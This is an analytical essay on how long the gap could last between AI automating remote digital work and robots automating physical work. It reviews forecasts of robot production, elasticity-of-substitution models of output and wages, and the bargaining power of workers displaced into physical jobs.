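Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He points out that remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering. To do all of it, a system would need spatial reasoning, real-time control, and the ability to predict how objects move and to keep learning, so it would mainly lack a body for physical work.

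Binder thinks adequate robot bodies already exist. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In these cases human brains made up for crude hands, and Binder expects AI to do the same.

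This is good evidence that clumsy hardware can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be there. The argument also applies to AI that can do *all* remote work, whereas the interval starts when machines do half of digital work. Automating the hardest remote jobs might take several more years, and people would still do most physical work in the meantime.

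Robots would spread quickly if they were as cheap as Binder expects. A humanoid contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. A full-sized robot that cost $30,000 and replaced one worker at $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it worked day and night. This estimate leaves out repairs, electricity and the cost of the AI.

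Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each one holds. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then uses a method by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by reinvesting its output. Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

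Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Building more factories makes little sense without workers to staff them, but an automated economy could build the workers too. If it reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because those are a small part of total output.

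Yearly doubling describes an economy that has already automated physical work, so it is of little use for estimating how long that automation would take. For the transition, Binder uses a simpler model with 71 sectors and finds that total production would take several years to double for the first time, because there would be few robots at the start and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and in the meantime factories might hire more people.

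Some tasks might take longer to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that the tasks take similar amounts of labour and that displaced workers can do the remaining one. The second assumption is weaker if, for example, the remaining task is repairing chip-making machines in Taiwan and the displaced workers are cashiers in Ohio.

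Davidson and Hadshar reach similar speeds by dividing the change into three stages:

1. AI systems direct people who do physical work, making them more productive.
2. Robots gradually replace those people, until factories can make more robots without human labour.
3. Very small machines build things at the scale of atoms, and could reproduce much faster than large ones.

In the first stage, which needs no new robots, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system would advise each of them in real time, improve how the factory runs and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the advice could roughly double each worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation might triple a typical firm's output, bringing it level with top firms. People who had lost desk jobs could double the number of manual workers.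 Together, these changes could multiply output by 12 (2 × 3 × 2), which the researchers round to about 10.

The tenfold figure is probably too high. Top firms may do well because of their machinery or location, which better instructions can't supply. Twice as many builders would also need twice as many tools. AI-directed human labour could shorten the interval by speeding up the construction of robot factories, or lengthen it by making people so productive that employers have less reason to replace them.

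For the second stage, Forethought expects the first doublings in the number of robots to take about a year to a few years. The latest doubling took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate this. The first compares the value of what factories produce with the cost of the factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and cheap AI labour could shorten that. The second estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. The simplest version gives about five months for a $100,000 robot, but including the cost of new factories raises the estimate to a year or two. Cheap AI labour might then halve it.

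Binder suggested the factory comparison to Davidson and Hadshar, so the similar results aren't fully independent. Both estimates assume that AI already controls robots about as well as people control their own bodies. They support a short period of construction once AI reaches that level, but don't show when it will.

### Factories, parts and repairs

Even if capable robots appeared tomorrow, manufacturers could build very few of them at first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months. Output of conventional robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, took about eight years to double.

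A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West, although American firms can convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 robots if none went to other uses.

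Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual tasks. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They compare this with the Second World War, when the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

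Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time. With about 160 million workers, half of that time is equivalent to the work of 37 million people. If each robot matched a person's pace and worked three shifts, the country would need about 12 million robots to do that work. At the 2030 rates, world production would reach that number in one to eight years. Adding the three years of expansion gives a rough estimate of four to eleven years from the arrival of capable robots to the end of the American interval.

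The low end assumes the United States buys every robot, and the high end assumes output stops growing in 2030. Driverless lorries and fixed machines would also do some of the work. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots and assume that people manage the expansion, so AI could speed it up.

Reliability problems could delay the whole process. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself without human labour. Lee thinks there is a less than 10% chance of this within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to at least 100 million robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

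Lee's main evidence is robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around an American university and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from common. Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99%. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be a bad purchase, even if it did excellent work between repairs.

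The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. She expects the main limit to be robots' brains, which AI is improving quickly, rather than their bodies. Lee replies that current hardware can't match the sense of touch and durability of human hands. Cotra's position is stronger for work that a simple gripper can do, and Lee's for jobs such as climbing telephone poles or repairing cables in crawl spaces.

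Their disagreement has limited relevance to the interval, because AI needing no human labour is a much stricter condition than machines doing half of physical work. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of the work in some jobs, with a person doing the rest. If that happened across the economy, the interval would end long before AI became self-sufficient.

### Approval, wages and the kind of work

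Governments can also slow the adoption of robots. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect professional standards to take 3 to 5 years to change, and licensing laws 5 to 15. Binder argues that a state that bans robots would lose business to one that allows them. That may be true of factories, which can move, but patients in Berlin can't easily use a hospital in Texas, and a city's streets stay under local rules.

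Low wages are another obstacle. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give an estimated operating cost of $10 to $12 an hour for the warehouse robot Digit, compared with $30 for human labour in the United States. The robot would lose money in a country where a warehouse worker costs $3 an hour. If Digit's hourly cost fell by 3% a year, the past rate of decline in robot prices, it would take about 43 years to fall from $11 to $3. At 40% a year, the recent decline in humanoid manufacturing costs that they cite from Goldman Sachs, the same fall would take less than three years.

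Binder's $30,000 robot would still pay for itself in about 60 weeks at a wage of $3 an hour, if it worked nonstop and needed no repairs. Low wages therefore protect jobs mainly when robots are expensive, slow or unreliable. They could also protect jobs in rich countries for a while if laid-off office workers competed for manual work and pushed pay down.

The interval also depends on the type of physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect machines to be able to do structured manual tasks, such as those at a fixed workstation, in 3 to 5 years. They give 7 to 15 years for unstructured tasks, such as construction and vehicle repair, and no date for tasks that combine fast sensing, movement and handling. They give about one year for digital tasks that are within AI's reach and free of professional or legal restrictions.

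These dates imply a shorter interval than the 7 to 15 years might suggest. On the same scale, work that isn't purely digital takes up 51.1% of US labour time, and 31 points of that is either observing and moving about or handling objects in predictable places. Machines could therefore be capable of more than half of physical work within three to five years, only two to four years after the digital tasks. Excluding tasks with professional or legal restrictions lowers the 31 points to 25.1, just under half of the 51.1. Passing half would then require either looser rules or machines that can do a small amount of unstructured work.

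However, this scale counts a task as within reach even if a person still does up to half of it. The dates also mark only when employers could start replacing people in large numbers, which for broad unstructured work is 2033 to 2038. Most of the buying and building would come later.

### Forecasts for both kinds of work

Few forecasts date both digital and physical automation. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) describes one of the clearest early examples, a survey of 352 AI researchers. Their median answers had AI outperforming people at writing school essays by 2026, driving lorries by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. The researchers evidently didn't expect all desk work to be automated first. The gap also depends on which tasks are compared, with one year between essays and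 lorries and 27 between essays and surgery.

Later surveys are less useful here. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers a survey of 2,778 researchers, but its headline date doesn't separate digital work from physical work. In a robotics survey reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025), 53.7% of respondents expected robots to adapt to new tasks without constant human control within five years. Respondents named cost as an obstacle most often (73.4%), which suggests many expected a delay between capable robots and widespread use.

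Forecasters of digital automation tend to focus on AI research and programming. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He expects that by then a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

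Cotra comes closest to forecasting the whole sequence. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones for any industry. At adequacy, machines could make some progress without people. At parity, losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up. She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, which would be around 2031.

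She then expects the resulting AI systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Automating the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on would mainly require building enough machines. Combined with her forecast of self-sufficient AI within about ten years, this suggests a gap of perhaps five years.

| Source | Digital work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
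| World Economic Forum (survey of 352 researchers) | School essays, 2026; bestselling book, 2049 | Lorry driving, 2027; surgery, 2053 |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Most unrestricted digital tasks, about 2027 | Structured, about 2029 to 2031; broad unstructured, 2033 to 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | Coding, mid-2028 | No date |
| METR | AI research, late 2032 | No date |
| Cotra | AI research without people, about 2031 | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not within ten years |
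| Lee | No date | Self-sufficient AI, median of 50 years |

The dates measure different things, so subtracting one column from the other would give a falsely precise estimate of the interval. AI research could also be automated well before ordinary office work, because it is the work AI companies understand best and have the strongest reasons to automate.

### What would give a few years, and what would give decades

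An interval of two to five years requires several things to go quickly. AI that takes over digital work would have to learn to control robots soon afterwards, from little new data. Manufacturers would have to expand production before the robots were fully ready, and governments would have to allow robots to work in public places. Much of the first half of physical work to be automated would have to be in driving, warehouses and factories, where robots already do best. Slow adoption in offices would shorten the interval further, because the interval would start later without necessarily ending later.

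The interval would last several decades only if digital automation went ahead while robots remained expensive or unreliable. Robots might need separate training for each new kind of workplace, or break too often to be worth buying. If their prices fell by only 3% a year, most employers would have little reason to replace people for a long time. Bara's figure of 81 years is based on even less favourable assumptions, with a very large cost difference and much slower growth in computing power than in recent years.

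A reasonable guess is that the interval would last five to fifteen years in the United States. Robots may be able to do much structured work by about 2030, but factories would then need years to build enough of them, and work in homes, hospitals and building sites would probably take longer to automate. In countries with much lower wages, the interval could start at about the same time and last considerably longer.

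## What happens to output and wages when only digital work is automated?

While only digital work is automated, it would become cheap and plentiful, and physical and in-person work would stay about as scarce as it is now. The economy would grow, but estimates of how much range from less than a fifth to more than thirtyfold. Most of the disagreement is about one number, which also largely determines how much of the gain reaches people who still work.

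### The elasticity of substitution

That number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose digital work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work. If firms then use 2% more of it relative to other work, the elasticity is 2, and digital work's share of spending rises. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and its share of spending falls even though firms use more of it. If the elasticity is 1, the shares stay the same.

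A restaurant with free bookkeeping, menus and advertising can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can prepare, which suggests a low elasticity of substitution between digital and physical work. But some of its customers might be just as happy playing a video game at home. The elasticity for a whole economy therefore depends on what people want to buy as well as on how firms produce it.

Automation can shrink or expand a sector's share of the economy. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI points out that farming shrank to 1% or 2% of US output as machines took over the work, because people wanted only so much food. Textiles became a larger part of the British economy after the power loom, because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap.

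### Barnett's model

Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A*[*aR*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*N*<sup>*p*</sup>]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of digital work, *N* is the amount of all other work, and *A* is general productivity. The weight on digital work is *a*, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *p*). Barnett sets *a* at 0.34, his estimate of the share of tasks that can be done remotely.

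Let *A*, *R* and *N* all start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. Suppose AI multiplies digital work by 100, and half of the displaced workers find other jobs. Out of every 100 workers, 34 lose digital jobs and 17 of those join the 66 who do other work, so *N* rises by 26%.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1, and output becomes 1 ÷ (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9. If employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output, the wage in non-digital work is multiplied by (*Y* ÷ *N*)<sup>1/elasticity</sup>, which here is (1.9 ÷ 1.26)², or about 2.3. The table shows the same calculation for two higher elasticities, with output and pay as multiples of their starting values.

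| Elasticity | Output | Non-digital workers' share of income | Their wage | Pay for an hour of digital work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 99% | 2.3 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 66% | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 31 | 4% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The economy grows most when digital work is assumed to replace almost anything, but human workers then get the smallest share of output. The ease of replacement that drives the growth also means nobody has to pay much for a cook or a nurse. Total pay for non-digital workers is about 1.9, 3.7 and 1.1 in the three cases, compared with 1 for all workers at the start, so people as a group earn less in the economy that has grown 31-fold than in the one that hasn't quite doubled.

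At an elasticity of 10, wages still rise by 40%, but almost all income goes to whoever owns the AI systems. Both happen because output rises faster than pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same combination in a different model. A worker who looked only at her pay might think automation was going well, even though her work would matter far less to the economy than before.

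With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited digital work from AI would raise output to only 1.91 times its starting level. A hundredfold increase in digital work would bring output close to that limit, so a thousandfold increase would add less than 1% more.

Barnett considers 0.5 pessimistic and thinks a value near 10 is more likely. If output doubled over a decade, growth would average about 7% a year, while a tenfold rise would require more than 25% a year. He also thinks the real figures could be higher, because the formula doesn't include the possibility that AI speeds up research.

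### What the formula leaves out

The calculation excludes the other half of the displaced workers. In a US workforce of about 160 million, losing 34% of jobs would displace 54 million people, and 27 million of them would have no job or wage. A physical worker's pay could more than double while average pay across everyone who previously had a job, including those now earning nothing, rose much less.

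The formula has no capital either, so it leaves out the data centres needed to multiply digital work by 100 and the vans and tools needed by the 27 million people added to physical work. It also treats output as a single product, but the price of software and legal advice would fall a long way, while rents might not. Someone who spends most of her income on housing and childcare would gain less than the wage column suggests.

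The model here also leaves out recessions. If laid-off office workers stop spending, cafés and builders lose customers, and wages there could fall at first. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its own, more detailed model assumes the economy always runs at full capacity, which rules out the slump that economists who study displacement may fear most.

### Does the evidence support a high elasticity?

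Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett thinks much of that fall happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. He argues that the loss should have been far larger if in-person work were hard to replace. Fitting his formula to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

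The pandemic mostly showed that many tasks could change location. An accountant who moved from an office to her kitchen table did the same digital work as before and didn't replace anyone's physical work. Nurses kept working on site, as did the farm workers, warehouse staff and delivery drivers who supplied food to people at home. To test the elasticity of substitution between digital and physical work, we would need to see what happens when physical work becomes scarce and digital work plentiful. This did happen in restaurants and hairdressers, where digital work often replaced very little. People watched more films at home, but their takeaway meals still needed a cook and a driver.

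Barnett acknowledges another explanation for the small fall in output: the share of work people can do remotely may be much larger than 34%. He says the distinction hardly matters, since automating that work would have a very large effect either way. That may be true of output, but the two explanations have opposite consequences for workers. If digital work is 60% of the total (roughly the share of workers who teleworked at the height of the pandemic) and the elasticity is only 0.5, the same calculation gives output of 4.3 times its starting level, with 97% of income going to non-digital workers. They get 4% if the elasticity is 10 and the digital share is 34%.

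Barnett also uses a proxy. Remote jobs often need a degree, so he looks at how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after correcting for journals' preference for publishing low estimates.

Skilled work and digital work overlap less than this comparison requires. Surgery is skilled but physical, and data entry is digital but needs little training. Another problem with the estimates is that graduates can replace unskilled workers partly because they can do physical work, such as waiting tables, which a language model can't do. The studies also observed only modest changes in the number of graduates, so their results may not hold for a hundredfold increase in digital work.

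The proxy therefore probably overstates the elasticity. Barnett takes his lower bound of 0.5 from studies of how people divide spending between food and everything else. That estimate fits the question no better than the proxy does, but it is closer to what several economists assume.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits everything else. If machines did an infinite amount of some tasks at no cost, output would still be finite, and would be multiplied by

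[1 ÷ (1 − *s*)]<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where *s* is the share of income that those tasks earned beforehand and σ is the elasticity. Labour receives about two-thirds of US output, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. With *s* at one-third, automating all of it infinitely well raises output by about 18%. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

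These results differ from Barnett's almost entirely because of the choice of elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying Jones and Tonetti's 1.5 by 1.26, to account for the 26% rise in non-digital work, gives the 1.9 in the table.

An 18% gain in output would come with a very large transfer of income. The automated third of the economy would earn nothing, because anything available in unlimited amounts is free. All income would go to the remaining two-thirds, which is half physical labour and half capital. If physical workers and capital owners kept splitting income evenly, physical workers' pay would rise by about 77%. Total pay would still fall, from 67% of the old level of output to 59%, because the cognitive workers' wages would be gone. How well people did by moving into physical work would depend on how many others did the same.

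Jones and Tonetti support their low elasticity between tasks with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. They also point out that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below 1 would predict.

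The computer evidence seems to me the better of the two because it at least concerns digital goods, though cheap computing is still different from AI that can do an analyst's whole job. An economy-wide estimate for capital and labour is less relevant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to whether a particular firm or industry can substitute AI for its workers. The elasticity may also change over time. People who would never have consulted a doctor by video in 2019 did so a year later, and a long interval would give them time to find more digital replacements for things they now do in person.

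An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems more likely than one near 10 for the first years of the interval. At 0.5, even unlimited digital work wouldn't quite double output. At an elasticity near 1, output could grow several-fold, but only after a huge increase in digital work.

Jones and Tonetti model physical and digital tasks in the same way. Machines improve at all of them, and firms automate each task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. But most of their examples of tasks that people might keep for decades are physical or in-person, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an old person with dementia through a confused night. If machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well and could never do the other 5%, output would rise only about 3.6-fold with the elasticity they use. After that, output would grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5%.

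Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly expects fast growth only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the March 2026 draft of his paper with Tonetti, annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at their historical pace. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth would be nearly 10% by 2040. A version that the blog Bayesian Investor discussed in July put the 2040 figure at 13%. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger expects at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. They disagree partly about how soon robots will arrive. If robots arrive soon after AI has taken over digital work, physical tasks won't hold back growth for long.

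### Why wages could fall first

Barnett's hundredfold increase in digital work describes the end of a process. Early in the interval, AI might have taken over many office jobs before anyone had built enough data centres, or enough of anything else, to make the remaining workers much more productive. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study that stage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.)

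In the model, physical tasks are hard computing problems, in line with Moravec's paradox. As computing improves, machines can do every task below a rising threshold of difficulty. A single stock of capital is spread across all the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes every remaining task more valuable, but it also pulls them down by moving people into a smaller set of tasks, where each extra worker adds less. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital growth. If capital grows quickly, workers become scarce relative to machines and wages rise, but if automation is faster, wages fall.

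Their formula can be applied to the automation of digital work. At the start of their simulations, machines already do 61% of tasks. Suppose AI takes over 34% of the work people still do before the capital stock has changed. Output rises by 26%, but the average wage falls by 31%, even though every displaced worker has found another job. Capital must grow by about 36% to bring the wage back to its starting level. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and at that pace the recovery would take about nine years. It would probably be faster, because the return on capital more than doubles in this example, which would attract investment.

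The formula also has a threshold beyond which wages collapse. If AI took over more than about 54% of people's work at once, there would be so little capital for each automated task that people and machines would compete directly, and wages would drop by 64%. The high estimate of the share of US working hours that software could automate without robots was 55%, almost exactly the threshold. The more likely range of 40% to 45% is below it, but automating that much work overnight would still cut wages by more than 40%.

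In Korinek and Suh's scenario closest to digital-first automation, a burst of automation spreads over several years and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once enough capital has built up. A five-year gap between digital and physical automation might end before wages began to recover, and a fifteen-year gap would include several years of rising wages.

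When AI first becomes able to do a task, there may be too few chips for it to do much of the work, so people keep doing the task. As companies add chips, wages fall. Further chips raise wages only after everyone has stopped doing the task, by making the work that people still do more productive. A shortage of chips would therefore protect office workers for a while and delay the gain to everyone else.

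Kording and Marinescu's model is closer to the definition of the interval because it automates only work that doesn't need a body or physical presence. They assume that this work and physical work are hard to substitute for each other, using an elasticity estimated for capital and labour in manufacturing. In their main simulation, wages rise, then fall as people crowd into physical work. Marinescu expects wage growth to slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*.

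Wages don't have to fall. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI capital double every six months during the transition, wages rose throughout and then levelled off. This fits Korinek and Suh's race, in which the danger is AI that replaces people before it can produce much more than they did. AI that does only as much bookkeeping as the people it replaced saves the firm money, but gives builders and nurses little extra to work with.

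### When machines can do physical work too

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work, including physical work by controlling machines. It treats physical tasks as requiring energy and computing power, so they differ from digital tasks only in cost. Its long-run results therefore describe the economy after the period in which only digital work is automated.

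In Restrepo's model, bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. Machines eventually do all of it. From then on, hiring a person only saves the computing power that would otherwise do her job, so her wage can't exceed the cost of that computing power. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model, and total pay never drops below its level before AI. If it did, workers could set up their own economy without AI and earn what they used to. The argument fails if these workers would have to bid against AI companies for scarce land or energy, though Restrepo thinks AI would expand the supply of both. The argument also applies only to total pay, so a translator may lose most of her income while an electrician's doubles.

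Restrepo's account of the transition is more useful for the interval itself. While a bottleneck task still needs people, those who can do it earn a premium because they are scarce. If a technical breakthrough then makes the last of their tasks automatable, and there is enough computing power to use it, their pay drops abruptly to the cost of having a machine do the work. The high wages for physical workers in the first two rows of the table would be this kind of premium, and would last only until robots could do their jobs. Bara instead assumes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks, so labour keeps a positive share of income.

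High wages for physical work would also give companies a reason to automate it sooner. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* credits the economist Phil Trammell with the point that well-paid human work is the most profitable kind to automate. A robot that loses money replacing a worker paid $30 an hour could be profitable if the same worker were paid $70.

### How many office workers would move?

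Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced workers find non-digital jobs isn't based on data about displaced workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who have lost a job they had held for at least three years. The share who were working again ranged from 49% in January 2010, after the financial crisis, to 70% in January 2020. So half is possible, but most of those people could look for the kind of work they already knew. An accountant displaced during the interval might find that accounting jobs had disappeared everywhere at once.

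However, not everyone whose work is automated would have to leave their employer. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on clients and strategy instead. If the service improves and gets cheaper, demand for it may rise enough to keep her busy. If demand doesn't rise enough, the firm needs fewer lawyers. Much of the work that remains in such jobs would be in person, so some office staff would move into non-digital work without changing employer.

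Some physical jobs are much easier to enter than others. A laid-off administrator could start in a warehouse or as a delivery driver within weeks. Becoming an electrician usually takes an apprenticeship of four or five years, and nursing takes a degree or diploma and a licence. Many office workers in their fifties couldn't do heavy building work.

Gans also explains how AI could make skilled jobs easier to enter. If software takes over the part of a job that requires expertise, more people can do what remains, and employment may rise while wages fall. AI-directed human labour would have this effect. It would help former office workers who move into repairs but hurt experienced technicians. If software instead takes over the routine part and leaves the difficult cases, fewer people qualify, and those who do can earn more.

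### What they would lose, and what they would do to wages

By Dingel and Neiman's figures, the average US job that can't be done from home pays about 31% less than the average job that can. A displaced worker who moved from one to the other might lose less than that, because the gap partly reflects education, which the worker would keep.

Studies of past layoffs suggest losses of a similar size. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost jobs at struggling firms had lasting earnings losses averaging 25% a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later found that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the long term when unemployment was below 6%, but 2.8 years' when it was above 8%. Tens of millions of office workers looking for jobs at once would be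 closer to the high-unemployment case, or worse. Since they would have to change occupation as well as employer, an initial loss of 30% to 40% seems a reasonable guess.

Rising physical wages might later make up for the pay cut, depending on the elasticity. With a 31% cut and the multiples in the table, someone who moved to physical work would eventually earn about 56% more than in her old job if the elasticity were 0.5. If it were 10, she would still earn about 5% less, even though the economy would be 31 times as large.

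Her arrival would also affect the people already doing physical work. In Barnett's formula, if AI replaces the digital work people used to do but adds no more, a 26% rise in non-digital workers lowers their wage by about 15% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at an elasticity of 10. But the wage recovers once digital work has also grown by 26%, whatever the elasticity. That growth is tiny next to a hundredfold increase, so on this account crowding would hold wages down only briefly.

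A shortage of equipment could make the problem last longer. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of US business income at about 35%. If that share holds for physical work, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is between 0.5 and 0.7, adding 26% more workers without adding equipment would lower wages there by 11% to 16%. If only a quarter of the displaced workers moved, the fall would be 6% to 8%. Marinescu told Penn Today that a shift towards in-person work would also require "actual buildings", such as coffee shops and restaurants. She and Kording suggest slowing automation somewhat and investing in such physical capital while there is time.

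Evidence on how sudden arrivals of workers affect wages is mixed. In 1980 the Mariel boatlift brought about 125,000 Cubans to the United States and increased Miami's labour force by around 7% within months. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages of other low-skilled workers there. Decades later, George Borjas re-examined the case and found that the pay of men without a high-school diploma had dropped by 10% to 30%, though his critics think the sample was too small and its make-up had changed. Even Card's result isn't very reassuring about 27 million office workers, because new arrivals in a city spend money there and create work for others, whereas a laid-off manager who becomes a driver already lived there and now spends less.

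Changes in pay would differ widely between physical jobs. Most displaced workers would probably move into delivery, cleaning, warehouse and basic care work, where pay could fall by more than the 11% to 16% average, at least until investment caught up. Few would enter licensed trades or nursing at first, and demand from a richer economy would push up pay there. Physical workers could then include both the people who gain most from digital automation and some of those it hurts most.

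## Would physical workers gain bargaining power?

Higher pay for physical workers wouldn't necessarily mean more bargaining power. An electrician may earn more because five firms want to hire her, then lose the increase once four of them finish building. Bargaining power depends on what she and her colleagues could win by refusing to work. In the period when digital work has been automated but physical work hasn't, a few organised groups in critical positions could win large concessions. Most physical workers would probably get a temporary rise in pay at best.

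### Pay as a bargain

Economists often describe pay as a worker's fallback plus a share of the joint gain from working together:

pay = *b* + *β*(*v* − *b* − *f*)

The worker's fallback, *b*, is what she could get without this employer, from another job or from benefits. The employer's fallback, *f*, is what it could make without her. If her work is worth *v* to the employer, the joint gain is *v* − *b* − *f*. Her bargaining power, *β*, is the fraction of that gain she gets, from 0 to 1.

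Suppose an hour of an electrician's work is worth $70 to a building firm. Suppose also that she could earn $30 elsewhere, the firm would make nothing without her, and they split the gain equally. The table shows how her hourly pay changes when one thing changes at a time. A robot that does the job for $60 an hour would let the firm make $10 without her, so *f* rises to 10.

| Situation | Joint gain | Pay |
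|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $50 |
| Her fallback falls to $20 | $50 | $45 |
| The value of her work rises to $100 | $70 | $65 |
| A robot can do the work for $60 an hour | $30 | $45 |
| A robot can do the work for $40 an hour | $10 | $35 |

Her bargaining power is one half in every row, yet her pay ranges from $35 to $65.

The $60 robot costs more than she did, so the firm wouldn't buy it at her old pay, but in this formula it still lowers her pay by $5 an hour. Some economists doubt that a threat to buy such a robot would work. Ken Binmore and colleagues argued that an alternative affects a bargain only if one side would prefer it to the deal on offer. On that view, the $60 robot doesn't affect her pay, and the $40 robot only caps it at $40.

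Workers with hardly any bargaining power can also be paid well if they could earn nearly as much elsewhere. Suppose a welder and a crane operator each do work worth $70 an hour. The welder could earn $60 elsewhere and gets a tenth of the $10 difference, so she earns $61. The crane operator could earn only $20 elsewhere, but his union secures four-fifths of the $50 difference, so he earns $60. If a slump lowers what each could earn elsewhere by $10, her pay drops to $52 and his to $58.

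### Scarcity and position

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished associational power, which workers get by organising, from structural power, which comes from their place in the economy. Beverly Silver, another sociologist, divided structural power into marketplace and workplace power. The British socialist group rs21 explains that marketplace power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment, or other income to live on. Workplace power comes from a position where stopping work also stops other people's work.

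In the formula, scarcity raises a worker's fallback. Holding a job that other people's work depends on raises the amount at stake, because if the worker stops, the employer also loses the output of everyone else who has to stop.

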